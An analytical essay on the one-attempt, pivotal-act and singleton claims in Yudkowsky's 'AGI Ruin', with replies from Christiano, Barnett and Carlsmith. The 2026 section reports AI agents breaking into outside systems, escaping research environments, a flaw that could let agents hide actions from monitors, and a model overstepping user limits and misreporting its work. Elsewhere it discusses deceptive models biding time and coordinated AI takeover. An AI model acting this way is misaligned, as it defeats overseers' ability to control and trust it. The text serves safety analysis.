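# First critical tries, pivotal acts and the single decisive system in MIRI's 2022 case for AI lethality

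## The 2022 list and three meanings of "one decisive system"

AI alignment is the attempt to build artificial intelligence whose aims do not clash disastrously with those of the people it affects. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argued that this attempt is failing and that the failure will probably kill everyone. Most of the essay's 43 numbered items are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can reason across all the fields in which humans can, and in time far better than they do. Yudkowsky makes three connected claims: humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a dangerous AI, weak systems cannot prevent strong ones, and safety therefore requires a "pivotal act", one large action that stops everyone else from building a lethal AI. In all three, a single AI or laboratory seems to decide the fate of the world. It is harder to say whether the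 claims depend on this, partly because "single" can mean several things.

### Where the list came from

Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. By MIRI's account, he founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had concluded that aligning such an AI would be a serious problem in itself, and the institute turned most of its research to alignment. It took its present name in 2013 and spent the next five years mainly on mathematical foundations. By 2020 its leaders had become pessimistic that their own research, or anyone else's, would succeed in time. MIRI published a series of strategic write-ups and dialogues with other alignment researchers in 2021 and 2022. It now wants all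 AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem.

The list appeared on 5 June 2022 on LessWrong, a community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's earlier writing. He had tried and failed several times to write an orderly account of why AGI would kill everyone. Different readers wanted different points answered first, and some complained when theirs had to wait. He published what he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants" because he thought the alternative was to publish nothing. The items overlap and do not form a proof, and two of them can describe the world differently without contradicting each other.

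Yudkowsky also takes two ideas for granted. Orthogonality is the thesis that a system can be highly intelligent in the service of almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and removing threats. He tells readers who doubt either one to find another introduction.

### What Section A argues, and what "alignment" means in it

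The three claims come from Section A of the list, which covers items 1 to 9. (Section B covers technical difficulties, and Section C covers the failings of the research field.) Section A is meant to show that nobody can avoid the problem. AI will not stop at human ability, and beyond some level it could overpower humanity. A fatal failure would leave no one to correct it. Holding back or building only weak systems does not help for long, because others will go ahead and build strong ones. Somebody must therefore use a strong AI to stop them, and any system able to do that will also be able to do great harm. If all of this holds, alignment has to work on a powerful system, under time pressure, without an earlier test at full strength.

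Yudkowsky sets a much lower standard of success than the word "alignment" suggests. He would accept a powerful AGI that carries out some pivotal engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for an AI with perfect values, a mathematical proof of safety, or good answers to moral dilemmas. A few lines later he lowers the standard further: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment".

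These standards differ, since an outcome with a thousand survivors meets the lower one but falls short of the other by billions of lives. Yudkowsky treats the gap as small. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from the near-certain death of everyone to anything better, and that reducing the risk below five percent would then take only slightly more effort. He gives little argument for this substantial claim. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a reader's condensed version of the list, uses a stricter standard, under which an AI counts as aligned if it does not cause an existential catastrophe. Philosophers normally use that phrase to include disasters that leave people alive but permanently ruin their prospects.

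Humans mostly agree that they don't want everyone dead, and the list's standard for alignment requires no more agreement than that. This low bar answers the common objection that humans don't agree on what is good, so there is nothing to align an AI with. But it also makes "aligned" weak praise, because an AI that installs its owner as dictator over a living population would qualify.

Yudkowsky also does not claim that alignment is impossible. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He draws a comparison with the history of neural networks. For decades most of them used sigmoid functions, which pass training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers later switched to a very simple function, max(*x*, 0), which worked much better. Something equally simple may exist for alignment, but he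 worries that nobody has it yet and that dangerous systems will be built whether or not anyone finds it first.

### The basic terms

A system is misaligned if its goals would lead it, given enough power, to kill everyone. A misaligned system that is harmless only because it is weak is passively safe. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge. A powerful system cannot be passively safe. He likens it to a nuclear core, which is safe only while its design keeps it from melting down.

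A decisive strategic advantage is enough power to take over the world against all opposition if the holder tries, though the holder may never try. How much power that takes depends on the opposition, so the same AI might have a decisive advantage in a world without rivals but not in a world with many. A decisive advantage also differs from the power to kill everyone. A group that released a deadly enough engineered plague might wipe out humanity, itself included, without ever having had a chance of ruling the world.

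The term "pivotal act" has a wider and a narrower sense. The entry on Arbital, an explanatory website that hosted much of MIRI's terminology, begins with the wider sense, an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. According to the forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term spread quickly after MIRI released its 2021 dialogues, and most people learned it from context without reading the entry. The claim in the list depends on the narrower sense, in which a pivotal act is one large action, done with a powerful AI, that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

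The remaining term is "singleton", which readers most often take to mean a ruling machine. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

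Bostrom's definition does not require a singleton to be a machine. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent AI that no one can threaten or thwart. Even a moral code that spreads across the whole world could qualify, if it is prescriptive enough to coordinate what everyone does and is monitored and enforced well enough to make joining worthwhile. A singleton may contain any number of people and groups with clashing goals, as a liberal democracy does. A world government is therefore only one kind of singleton. All kinds can solve global coordination problems, and the first such problem Bostrom mentions is dangerous arms races.

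He does not mention treaties by name, but an effective treaty regime fits the same reasoning. Suppose that states banned certain AI systems and could detect and stop any violator, including a signatory that changed its mind. The world would then have a single highest agency on that question, whatever states did about everything else. If no one could build a dangerous system in defiance of the regime, it would serve the purpose of a singleton as far as the danger from AI is concerned. A treaty that any state could leave on three months' notice would not. On a strict but fair reading of Bostrom's definition, even the effective regime falls short of the control he describes, because it collects no taxes and draws no borders, but those powers are not needed to prevent the danger from AI.

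### Three kinds of "one"

"One decisive system" can mean a dominant system, which is one AI agent that has a decisive strategic advantage by itself; a leading project, which is one developer far ahead of the others; or a singleton, which is one world order able to stop everyone else. These are easy to confuse because all three occur together in the most dramatic scenario, where a laboratory gets far ahead, its AI becomes able to defeat all opposition, and the AI or its owners take charge of the world. However, each can exist without the other two. Bostrom regards a singleton as a plausible outcome if one agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI, but he presents this as one route among several.

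Take three companies, A, B and C, that all build AI.

- **A leading project alone.** A is two years ahead of B and C. Its best model does useful research, but the police could walk into the data centre and switch it off. No AI is dominant, and no authority can stop B and C from catching up.
- **A dominant system alone.** The companies are level, a week or two apart. B's model copies itself onto a great many hacked machines and improves there until no combination of companies, governments and rival models could defeat it. B was never far ahead, and it has no more control over the model than anyone else has. Until the model makes its move there is no singleton either, since governments still tax, legislate and command their armies.
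- **A singleton alone.** The companies are level and their models are all weak. An international body inspects every large data centre and can shut down any of them, whatever the host government thinks about it.

The middle case, a dominant system, is the least stable, because such a system soon becomes a singleton if it uses its power and leaves anyone alive to govern. The distinction between dominant systems and singletons still matters, because an obedient AI might have the power to take over but never be ordered to use it.

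Yudkowsky does not keep the three meanings separate. In Lethality 3 he writes about "something smart enough" to kill, which suggests a dominant system. In Lethality 5 the danger is that Meta's Facebook AI Research lab catches up with "the leading actor" six months later, which suggests a leading project. Lethality 6 places the pivotal act in a period when the actors with AGI are "few or one", which allows for more than one. In Lethality 4 he expects five more actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Lethalities 34 and 35 are about a world with many superintelligences, twenty of them in one example.

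The list is less explicit about a singleton. A successful pivotal act would give somebody, at least for a while, the power to stop all other builders of AGI. Lethality 24 describes a more complete version, a "Sovereign", which is an AI that people could safely leave in charge of the whole future because it wants what humanity would want on reflection. Yudkowsky thinks building one is far out of reach for a first try.

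Timing explains some of the variation. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* says that the leading organisation will be able to create AGI first and that weaker organisations will follow. On this reading, Lethality 6 is about the interval before weaker organisations create AGI, and Lethalities 34 and 35 are about the world afterwards. The reading is sensible and removes most of the apparent conflict, but it assumes that the interval is long enough for the leader to act, which was disputed from the start. Many alignment researchers in 2022 expected AI to advance without any project gaining a vast lead, and expected smaller disasters before any fatal one.

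### A test for each claim

Each claim therefore needs checking against each kind of "one" separately, by removing that kind, keeping the claim's other assumptions, and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. Without a dominant system, no AI can defeat all opposition alone, though several might do it together. Without a leading project, several developers reach the dangerous level within weeks of each other. Without a singleton, nobody ever becomes able to stop everyone else, whether by machine, government or treaty.

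Lethality 1 passes easily. Yudkowsky argues there that AI will not stall at human ability, citing AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the game Go after about a day of playing against itself. If the argument works for one system, it also works for ten equal systems from ten laboratories, under any world order.

Lethality 2 gives a more mixed result. It says that a sufficiently powerful AI with even a modest channel to the outside world will easily acquire "overpowering capabilities", but the argument for this depends on whom the AI has to overpower. If it faces only humans, the argument may well hold. If it also faces nine AIs of equal strength, it can't count on defeating them, so it has no decisive strategic advantage. Humans may still be in as much danger as before, because they are weaker than any of the ten. And if the ten AIs can strike a bargain and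 act as one agent, they have a decisive strategic advantage as a group.

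## The claim that only one attempt is allowed

Lethality 3 is the claim that humanity has to align a dangerous AI on the first attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to try again. This condition makes the overpowering abilities in Lethality 2 much harder to prepare for. The argument has four steps.

1. Below some level of ability, a misaligned AI cannot kill everyone. Its developers can see what went wrong, fix it and try again.
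2. Above that level, a misaligned AI kills everyone, and nobody is left to fix anything.
3. Sooner or later somebody will run an AI above that level.
4. The first AI that anybody runs above it must therefore already be aligned, or everyone dies.

Yudkowsky calls this first operation above the dangerous level the "first critical try". Step 3 comes from Lethalities 4 and 5, where he argues that if one developer holds back, others will go ahead.

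The argument is about the penalty for failure, not its likelihood. Someone who can take an exam only once may still be sure to pass. Yudkowsky thinks the penalty matters so much because people usually solve hard problems by getting them wrong many times first. He expects that if humanity could go back four years after each disaster and try again, it would work out within a century which ideas about alignment were right. He treats the single attempt as separate from the time limit in Lethality 4, and writes that either alone would be a terrible threat by historical standards.

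### Where the dangerous level lies

Yudkowsky gives five examples of systems above the line. Several involve a "nanosystem", or molecular-scale machinery, his standard example of a technology that could kill everyone.

- (a) The AI is able to build a nanosystem, and people have authorised it to do so.
- (b) It is able to build one, and also able to get onto the internet without permission and pay a human to put the ingredients together.
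- (c) It can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks.
- (d) It understands people well enough to work them like machinery, and it has some two-way contact with them.
- (e) It can improve itself until (b) or (d) describes it.

In most of these examples the danger depends on circumstances as well as intelligence. A developer could therefore cross the line just by giving an existing model a new permission, while better containment raises the ability a system needs before it becomes dangerous. Developers may not know which attempt is the critical one, and Yudkowsky stresses that no authority will tell them which details they have to get right.

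One participant in a later LessWrong discussion distinguished a critical try from a deadline. An asteroid on course for Earth sets a deadline. If there is time to send a mission, watch it fail and send another, the first mission is not a critical try. But if the only defence is a shield close to the planet, which nobody can test until the asteroid arrives, relying on it is a critical try, because a failure rules out another attempt.

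### Why lessons from safe systems may not carry over

In lethalities 10, 12 and 13, Yudkowsky argues that developers can't learn everything they need from weak systems. If they could, having only one try with a strong system would hardly matter.

A common way to train an AI is to let it act, score what it does and adjust it to score better. Yudkowsky argues in Lethality 10 that nobody can teach alignment this way to a system that can already kill them, because the first bad score would come too late for them to correct it. He says developers have to train weaker systems under safe conditions and hope that the good behaviour lasts when conditions become dangerous. Machine-learning researchers call such a change a distributional shift. The situations a system meets in use differ from those it met in training, so it may not behave as well.

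In Lethality 12, Yudkowsky expects a large shift when a system becomes much more intelligent, because it will have more options in the world and probably new ways of thinking. Some faults may appear only at the higher level, while others may go away after a first patch and return when the system gets smarter.

Lethality 13 is about the order in which alignment problems appear. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that deliberately behaves well to deceive its programmers. Lacking better information, he guesses that this problem appears about halfway through the order, so around half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear in systems that may already be deceiving their programmers. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory, but he thinks this helps only to the extent that they forecast the problems correctly, manage to produce all of them, and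 find solutions that still work outside the laboratory.

He admits that the figure of one half comes from ignorance, and a different guess would change it. If deception were among the last problems to appear, researchers would already have met most of the others. The three items give good reasons to expect that some lessons will not carry over, but they do not show how many.

### Whether anyone can learn beforehand

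The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered the list in the same month. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he accused Yudkowsky of often moving from that claim to a different one, which Christiano rejected, that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He pointed out that researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, as well as standards they could not yet meet for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Both let researchers try things and fail safely before the critical try.

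Christiano also doubts that alignment will have to survive the drastic shift of Lethality 12, because developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more intelligent, so no single step is large. He responds to Lethality 13 by arguing that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, everyone dies regardless of the later problems, and if they succeed, they can study those problems too. He therefore thinks Lethality 13 barely changes the overall odds.

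Christiano is still not optimistic about the outcome. He thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late. He concludes that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only a little harder.

Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, had privately written his own list of disagreements, which he posted beneath Christiano's. Like Christiano, he thought that talk of a first critical try played down the value of trial and error on tries that are not critical. AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to practise dealing with deception. Marks was more hopeful than Christiano about commercial pressure. He suggested that many products might depend on solving alignment problems, since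 nobody can deploy a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things.

The charge that Yudkowsky slides between statements is weak against Lethality 3, where he writes that people can gather "all sorts of information" from less powerful systems. It is stronger against the list as a whole. Lethalities 12 and 13 make it plausible that some lessons will not carry over to more powerful systems, but his near certainty of disaster also requires at least one of those failures to be fatal.

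Christiano's small steps are also less reassuring if the AI knows whether it can defeat its developers. Suppose that version 9 of a model could not defeat them and version 10, only slightly smarter, could. If both versions had hostile aims, the model would have every reason to behave well until version 10, so a small change in ability could bring a complete change in conduct. But this requires an AI that has hostile aims, hides them and judges its own strength accurately. If version 8 overrated itself and attacked too early, it would warn everyone.

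### "First try" or "last try"

Another critic, Matthew Barnett, objected to the word "first". He was commenting on Tom Barnes's *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which introduced a report by Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises donors. The report warned that developers must give a powerful AI an aligned objective on the first try. Barnett replied that the first general AI systems would be too weak to disempower humanity, since existing systems were already fairly general and still far from able to do so. Developers would therefore make many attempts at alignment before any system became more powerful than the rest of humanity. He thought the system that finally did was "better viewed as a 'last try' than a 'first try'". He added that AI would probably help build that system, so it was unclear how far the attempt would be humanity's own.

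Barnett also considered whether "one try" might mean that nobody can reverse the decision to deploy AI widely. He thought this was probably true, but no more true of AI than of electricity or the internet, so he considered it a poor basis for any particular policy.

The objection works against anyone who thinks the first AGI of any kind decides everything, but it does not refute Lethality 3, where "first" means the first above the dangerous level. Barnett's last try and Yudkowsky's first critical try are the same event. Calling it the last try usefully draws attention to all the evidence people will have gathered by then, but it does not make failure any less final.

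It is also wrong to call the attempt the "last" if it succeeds, because developers would then probably build another generation, which could again kill everyone if it were misaligned. If, to use invented numbers, ten successive generations each carried an independent 5% risk of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all ten would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the total risk would be about 40%. The first critical try would account for only five of those forty percentage points. To hold the total at 5%, developers would have to cut the risk of each generation to about 0.5%.

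Real risks would not be independent. A method that aligned one dangerous system might well work on its close successor, and an aligned system could help to check the next one. If each generation carried half the risk of the one before, the total would stay below 10% however many generations followed. But a shared mistake might go unnoticed for several generations and then be fatal. In either case, more critical tries could follow the first unless somebody stops the series.

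### Yudkowsky's restatement of 2026

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a long essay in 2026. He complained that people at AI companies and in AI safety kept misunderstanding the phrase "one shot", and suggested calling it the Irretrievability Problem instead. Much of the essay is about capable people who prepared carefully for something they could attempt only once and still failed.

NASA's engineers knew that nobody could go to Mars to repair the Viking 1 lander, so they built it to accept new software by radio. The lander worked there for six years. In November 1982 the ground team sent an update to protect the ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and no further update could reach the lander to fix the error. Yudkowsky concludes that a clever repair channel makes an inaccessible machine easier to manage without making it accessible, just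 as wings do not make an aeroplane weightless.

Yudkowsky uses the loss of the Mars Observer to show that people can learn a great deal before an attempt and still not learn enough. The probe cost $813 million and flew for eleven months before NASA lost contact with it, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had earlier probes to learn from, had test chambers on the ground and knew the relevant physics, but its tests on Earth did not reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

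From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, an expensive chain of forts, applying lessons from the First World War. Its commanders left a gap at the forested Ardennes. They estimated that a German army would need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, which would leave time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through fast enough to defeat them, and France had no second chance to extend the line. Experience had made the commanders wrongly confident. The case is also meant for readers who take comfort in gradual change. The German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France could not rebuild its forts in the time between them.

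The Soviet engineers who designed the Chernobyl reactor had a written theory of why it would not explode, and reactors of that design ran for years before one did. Yudkowsky argues that even serious people with a real theory often produce something that only almost works. He thinks AI developers have no such theory, and he compares them to medieval alchemists, who had plenty of recipes that worked but did not know why.

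Yudkowsky connects this to AI with a more everyday example. Lending a man ten dollars can't show whether he would steal a billion, because a sensible thief would pay back the ten. In the same way, a test is safe only if the AI is too weak to kill everyone, and an AI that reasons correctly will know this. He also warns against treating many small chances as many large ones. A shoe company can try out many designs, but an ordinary start-up gets one chance to become a successful business.

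### Replies to the historical cases

Some readers corrected the history of the Maginot Line. One, citing the military historian Bret Devereaux, pointed out that the line was supposed to push any German attack north into the Low Countries, where the French could meet it. The reader agreed that this does not refute the argument.

A more damaging reply was that Germany also had only one attempt, and it won. Both sides in a war suffer if they fail, yet one of them often succeeds, so having a single attempt does not by itself make the odds bad. Another reader asked whether an AI that tried to take over would also get only one attempt. That particular AI probably would. But the commenter who had raised the German example doubted that a failed takeover would lead people to prevent all later ones. If he is right, humans would have to defeat every attempt, because a single success by any AI would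 be enough.

In the most interesting reply, a commenter says that at least two people had independently worked out, in classified reports, how the Chernobyl reactor could explode under the conditions in which it later did. The authorities thought the technical fix too expensive and relied on a rule in the operating manual, although the control room did not display the number that operators needed to obey it. If this account is correct, the danger had been identified in time and the institution failed to deal with it. Viking 1 seems similar, since people on Earth could have caught the faulty update with more care. So does the Maginot Line, because, as Yudkowsky himself mentions, French commanders had ignored war games in which the Germans came through the Ardennes.

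Of the four cases, only the Mars Observer seems to have failed because of a fault that the available tests could not have been expected to reveal. All four support the claim that some failures cannot be undone. But they give more support to Christiano's worry that people will not act on what they could know than to the idea that hidden problems are the main danger.

Yudkowsky also chose cases that ended badly, so they cannot show how often such projects fail. Even Viking 1 reached Mars and worked there on the first attempt. He accepts that engineers sometimes succeed with one try, but thinks this is partly because they refuse hopeless projects. In his view, an aerospace engineer would refuse to build a superintelligence with present methods, just as they would refuse to build a contagious virus that makes people immortal. He may be right, but that depends on how hard alignment is, which the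 four cases do not establish.

### How much learning is enough

The discussion narrowed the dispute. Few participants denied that there could be a first critical try or that experiments on weaker systems teach something. A defender of the essay compared the critics to a man who hears a painter ask whether this month's sales will cover the rent and answers that selling paintings brings in money. One of the critics' defenders agreed that the question was one of quantity, but objected that the essay contained no argument that could settle it for AI.

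A second example, again with invented numbers, shows why "enough" is a demanding standard. Suppose there are 20 alignment problems, any one of which would kill everyone if developers missed it, and developers have a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one beforehand, independently of the rest. Their chance of fixing all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the chance for each problem rises to 99%, the overall chance rises to 82%. To reach 95% overall, they would need about 99.7% for each.

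Developers who understood nine problems in ten would have learned a great deal but would probably still die. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the problems are independent. If a single insight revealed either all the problems or none, the chance of finding all of them would be 90%. Christiano's reply to Lethality 13 describes a dependence of this kind, in which solving deception would make it possible to study the later problems. The number 20 and the assumption that every missed problem is fatal are also arbitrary.

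One commenter addressed that last assumption by distinguishing a misaligned AI that secretly plans to seize power from one that merely cheats on its tasks or applies its training clumsily in new situations. The commenter thought that only the first kind of failure is existential, so the share of failures that take this form is one of the main things in dispute. The other failures could still be very harmful, especially in a powerful system, but people would have a better chance of noticing them and trying again.

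One proposal on LessWrong for getting more attempts was to test alignment designs on AIs inside a simulated world. The AIs would not know they were in a simulation, and even their worst failures would be confined to it. Developers would then use the successful design to train new systems in reality. Critics replied that if the simulated AIs are intelligent enough to be informative, the simulation has to contain them at the first attempt, and that if they are much weaker, the most important problems may not show up. Developers would also have to implement even a perfect design correctly the first time it mattered. The proposal could still improve the odds, but it only moves the critical try elsewhere.

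### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI had several chances to learn from failure in 2026. In July, agents that it was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that its changes included tighter network restrictions and automated monitors that look for attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

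The company also used the failure to design a test for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and added "honeypots", traps that tempt a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell for the traps in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer.

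This is the kind of learning Christiano and Marks had in mind, but it was incomplete. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, in simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards, found Astra more prone to unsanctioned attacks than earlier models. A model can evidently pass a test based on the last failure and still do badly on a different test.

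In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days, and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. In a review earlier in the year, two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified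 this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

At the end of September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It was also less reliable when it explained what it had done. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company kept the same base model and planned to find the root cause and reward the correct behaviour in further training. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that by mid-November it was releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

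Supporters of trial and error can point here to a fault that a developer found in testing, and to a product that it withdrew and replaced within two months. Marks's guess about commercial pressure also looks more plausible than it did in 2022, now that OpenAI has cancelled a planned launch over a model that overstepped its limits. Yudkowsky could answer that GPT-6.1 is a small example of Lethality 12, because a problem that OpenAI had reduced in one model came back in a more capable one.

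The episodes cannot settle the matter, because people survived all of them. They stopped the agents, studied what had happened and tried again, which is what Yudkowsky expects below the dangerous level. The September model gained unauthorised access to the internet, which is the first half of his example (c). To count as a critical try, it would also have needed to be able to build something smarter than itself on hacked machines. Many of OpenAI's repairs improved containment and monitoring. These repairs raise the level at which a system becomes dangerous, but they do not show how a misaligned system would behave above it.

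A clean test result also does not distinguish an aligned model from one that recognises the test. The record of later models would be more informative if researchers predicted, before each release, which faults would appear. If their predictions were usually right, and serious new kinds of fault became rare as models became more capable, that would support Christiano's confidence in experiments, while repeated surprises would support Yudkowsky's position.

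One company's lessons also have to change what the others do. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that days before OpenAI announced its August pause, its rival Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic may have been right about its own models. But with several developers, whichever gets there first makes the first critical try, and it may not be the one that learned the most.

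### What the claim requires

The one-attempt claim does not require a leading project. If three laboratories are level and one of them runs the first dangerous system, a failure would be just as fatal as if that laboratory had been ahead. The claim does not require a singleton either. Without one, nobody can stop other laboratories from making their own critical tries, and the risks accumulate as they did over the ten generations.

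The claim that only one attempt is allowed does require a failure that nobody can reverse. A dominant system that turned on humanity would cause one, but so could an engineered plague or an alliance of several AIs. A society that had handed its power grids, banks and armies to AI might also be unable to take them back, even if no single system was stronger than all the others.

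## Whether the one-attempt claim holds when there are many AI systems

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked in what sense there has to be a first critical try. He ties it to the first moment when AIs hold a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. From then on, people have to rely on the AIs' choices rather than on the limits of their abilities. Carlsmith points out that a group of AIs could hold this advantage, with or without an agreement among them, though most discussions assume that a single AI holds it. He distinguishes four types of decisive strategic advantage.

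| Type of advantage | What leads to disaster | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral:** one AI agent could take over without help from any other | That agent tries | Avoidable, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| **Coordination:** a set of AIs could take over together and are able to coordinate | They all try, and they coordinate | Harder to avoid, because people will probably use some AIs to restrain others |
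| **Short-term correlation:** humans would lose control if a set of AIs all sought power within a short period, even separately | They all do so within that period | Harder still, because cutting the links between AIs does not prevent it |
| **Long-term correlation:** the same, but over a long period | They all do so at some point in the longer period | Easier than the short-term type, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

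Carlsmith counts AI systems by agent, not by running program, and treats a set of AIs as one agent if they share an origin and work towards the same outcome in the world. A laboratory that runs a million copies of a model, all with the same aim, has one agent. If each copy cares only about what happens to itself, the laboratory has a million agents. Two AIs from different laboratories are always two agents, even if their goals match.

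Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single agent ever has a unilateral advantage. Power, including power from AI, would have to stay widely spread, and defences would have to improve as fast as the means of attack. An AI that copies or improves itself quickly, or that starts far ahead of the others, would make this difficult. He adds that the ability to take over is a matter of degree. Each new AI may have a somewhat better chance of succeeding than the last, in which case nobody can identify the first one able to take over.

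The two correlation types are the least familiar. For example, one AI might escape from a laboratory and spread through server farms in one country, and another might later do the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. The two AIs might even be enemies. If such escapes build up faster than people can deal with them, humans could lose control even though no AI planned a joint takeover.

How fast people can respond then matters a great deal. People might be able to contain one escaped AI at a time but not two. If two AIs escape at random, independent moments in the same year, the chance that the escapes overlap is about 7.5% when containment takes two weeks and 75% when it takes six months.

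Real attempts might not be independent. A war or natural disaster could give many AIs a good opportunity to act at the same time. One visible attempt could also set off others, because the remaining AIs might hope to share in the gains or fear much tighter control if the first attempt fails. Christiano had earlier described a similar cascade, in which automated systems go wrong one after another during a crisis until nobody can recover. Carlsmith says that a rebellion other AIs join after seeing it begin falls somewhere between the coordinated and uncoordinated types.

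### When only other AIs can hold an AI back

The obvious way to stop one AI from becoming dominant is to use other AIs to counter it. A company that fears a superhuman hacker will want a superhuman defender, and a government that faces an automated army will want its own. Carlsmith considers an argument that using AIs this way leads directly to the second type of advantage.

1. Sooner or later somebody builds an AI, call it A, that would have a decisive advantage if other powerful AIs, B, C and D, did not hold it in check.
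2. Without the help of B, C and D, humans could not stop A.
3. So A, B, C and D could take over together.

He thinks step 1 is likely if AI development continues without slowing down, and more likely than any AI gaining a unilateral advantage. But there are ways to avoid it. AI systems that are not agents, and so pursue no aims of their own, might do some of the guarding. Ordinary tools whose properties humans can verify might do more of it, and in some fields defence may be easier than attack.

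Step 1 does not strictly imply that the four AIs have a coordination advantage, because they also have to be able to coordinate. Two bank employees who each hold one key to a vault could rob it together, but not if they have never met and every message between them passes through the manager. Similarly, B, C and D may have no private way to reach an agreement with A. Carlsmith thinks that research on keeping AIs from coordinating is neglected and could be an important line of defence while AIs are only somewhat superhuman. He is much less hopeful about highly superintelligent AIs whose dealings humans cannot follow. On balance, he expects some set of AIs to gain a coordination advantage eventually if nobody stops development.

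The plotters may not need to coordinate much. B, C and D only have to let A act, which takes fewer messages and leaves less evidence than fighting on A's side. But if any one of them could stop A alone, all of them have to let it act.

### Ten systems with a one-in-ten chance

A calculation shows how much depends on the number of AIs needed for a takeover. Suppose there are ten systems, and each has a 10% chance of seeking power given the opportunity. They may decide independently, or be copies that always make the same decision.

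| Systems needed for a takeover | Risk with ten independent systems | Risk with ten copies that decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 65% | 10% |
| Any three | 7% | 10% |
| Any five | 0.16% | 10% |
| All ten | 0.00000001% | 10% |

The 65% is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, and the last figure in the same column is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Many independent AIs are therefore far more dangerous than one if any of them could take over alone, and far safer if they all have to take part. The number of copies of a single AI makes no difference, since ten copies would all make the same decision.

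The tiny figure in the bottom row also depends heavily on the assumption that the systems behave independently. If there is a 2% chance that a shared flaw in training makes all ten seek power together, the risk is at least 2%, which is 200 million times as high. Anyone who relies on many AIs to keep each other in check therefore needs to know much more about what the systems have in common than about how trustworthy each one is.

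The calculation also treats the 10% as fixed, but an AI has more reason to rebel if it expects the other nine to join than if it expects them to stay loyal.

Some human groups already have coordination advantages. No one person could take over the world alone, but the officers of an army could often take over their own country if they all agreed to. Carlsmith asks how much of people's sense of safety from such groups comes from the members' good motives and how much from other obstacles, and whether those obstacles would also hold back AIs. Officers have families in the country they would be seizing, they disagree about who should rule, and they cannot be sure that a fellow plotter will not report them. Only the last two obstacles apply at all readily to AIs, and Yudkowsky expects neither to stop them.

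### Why Yudkowsky expects AIs to join forces

The hope he rejects is based on the idea that AIs misaligned with humans are probably misaligned with each other too, so they have no loyalty to one another. People also act first and can choose the conditions in which the AIs meet, as *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* concedes before arguing for the other side.

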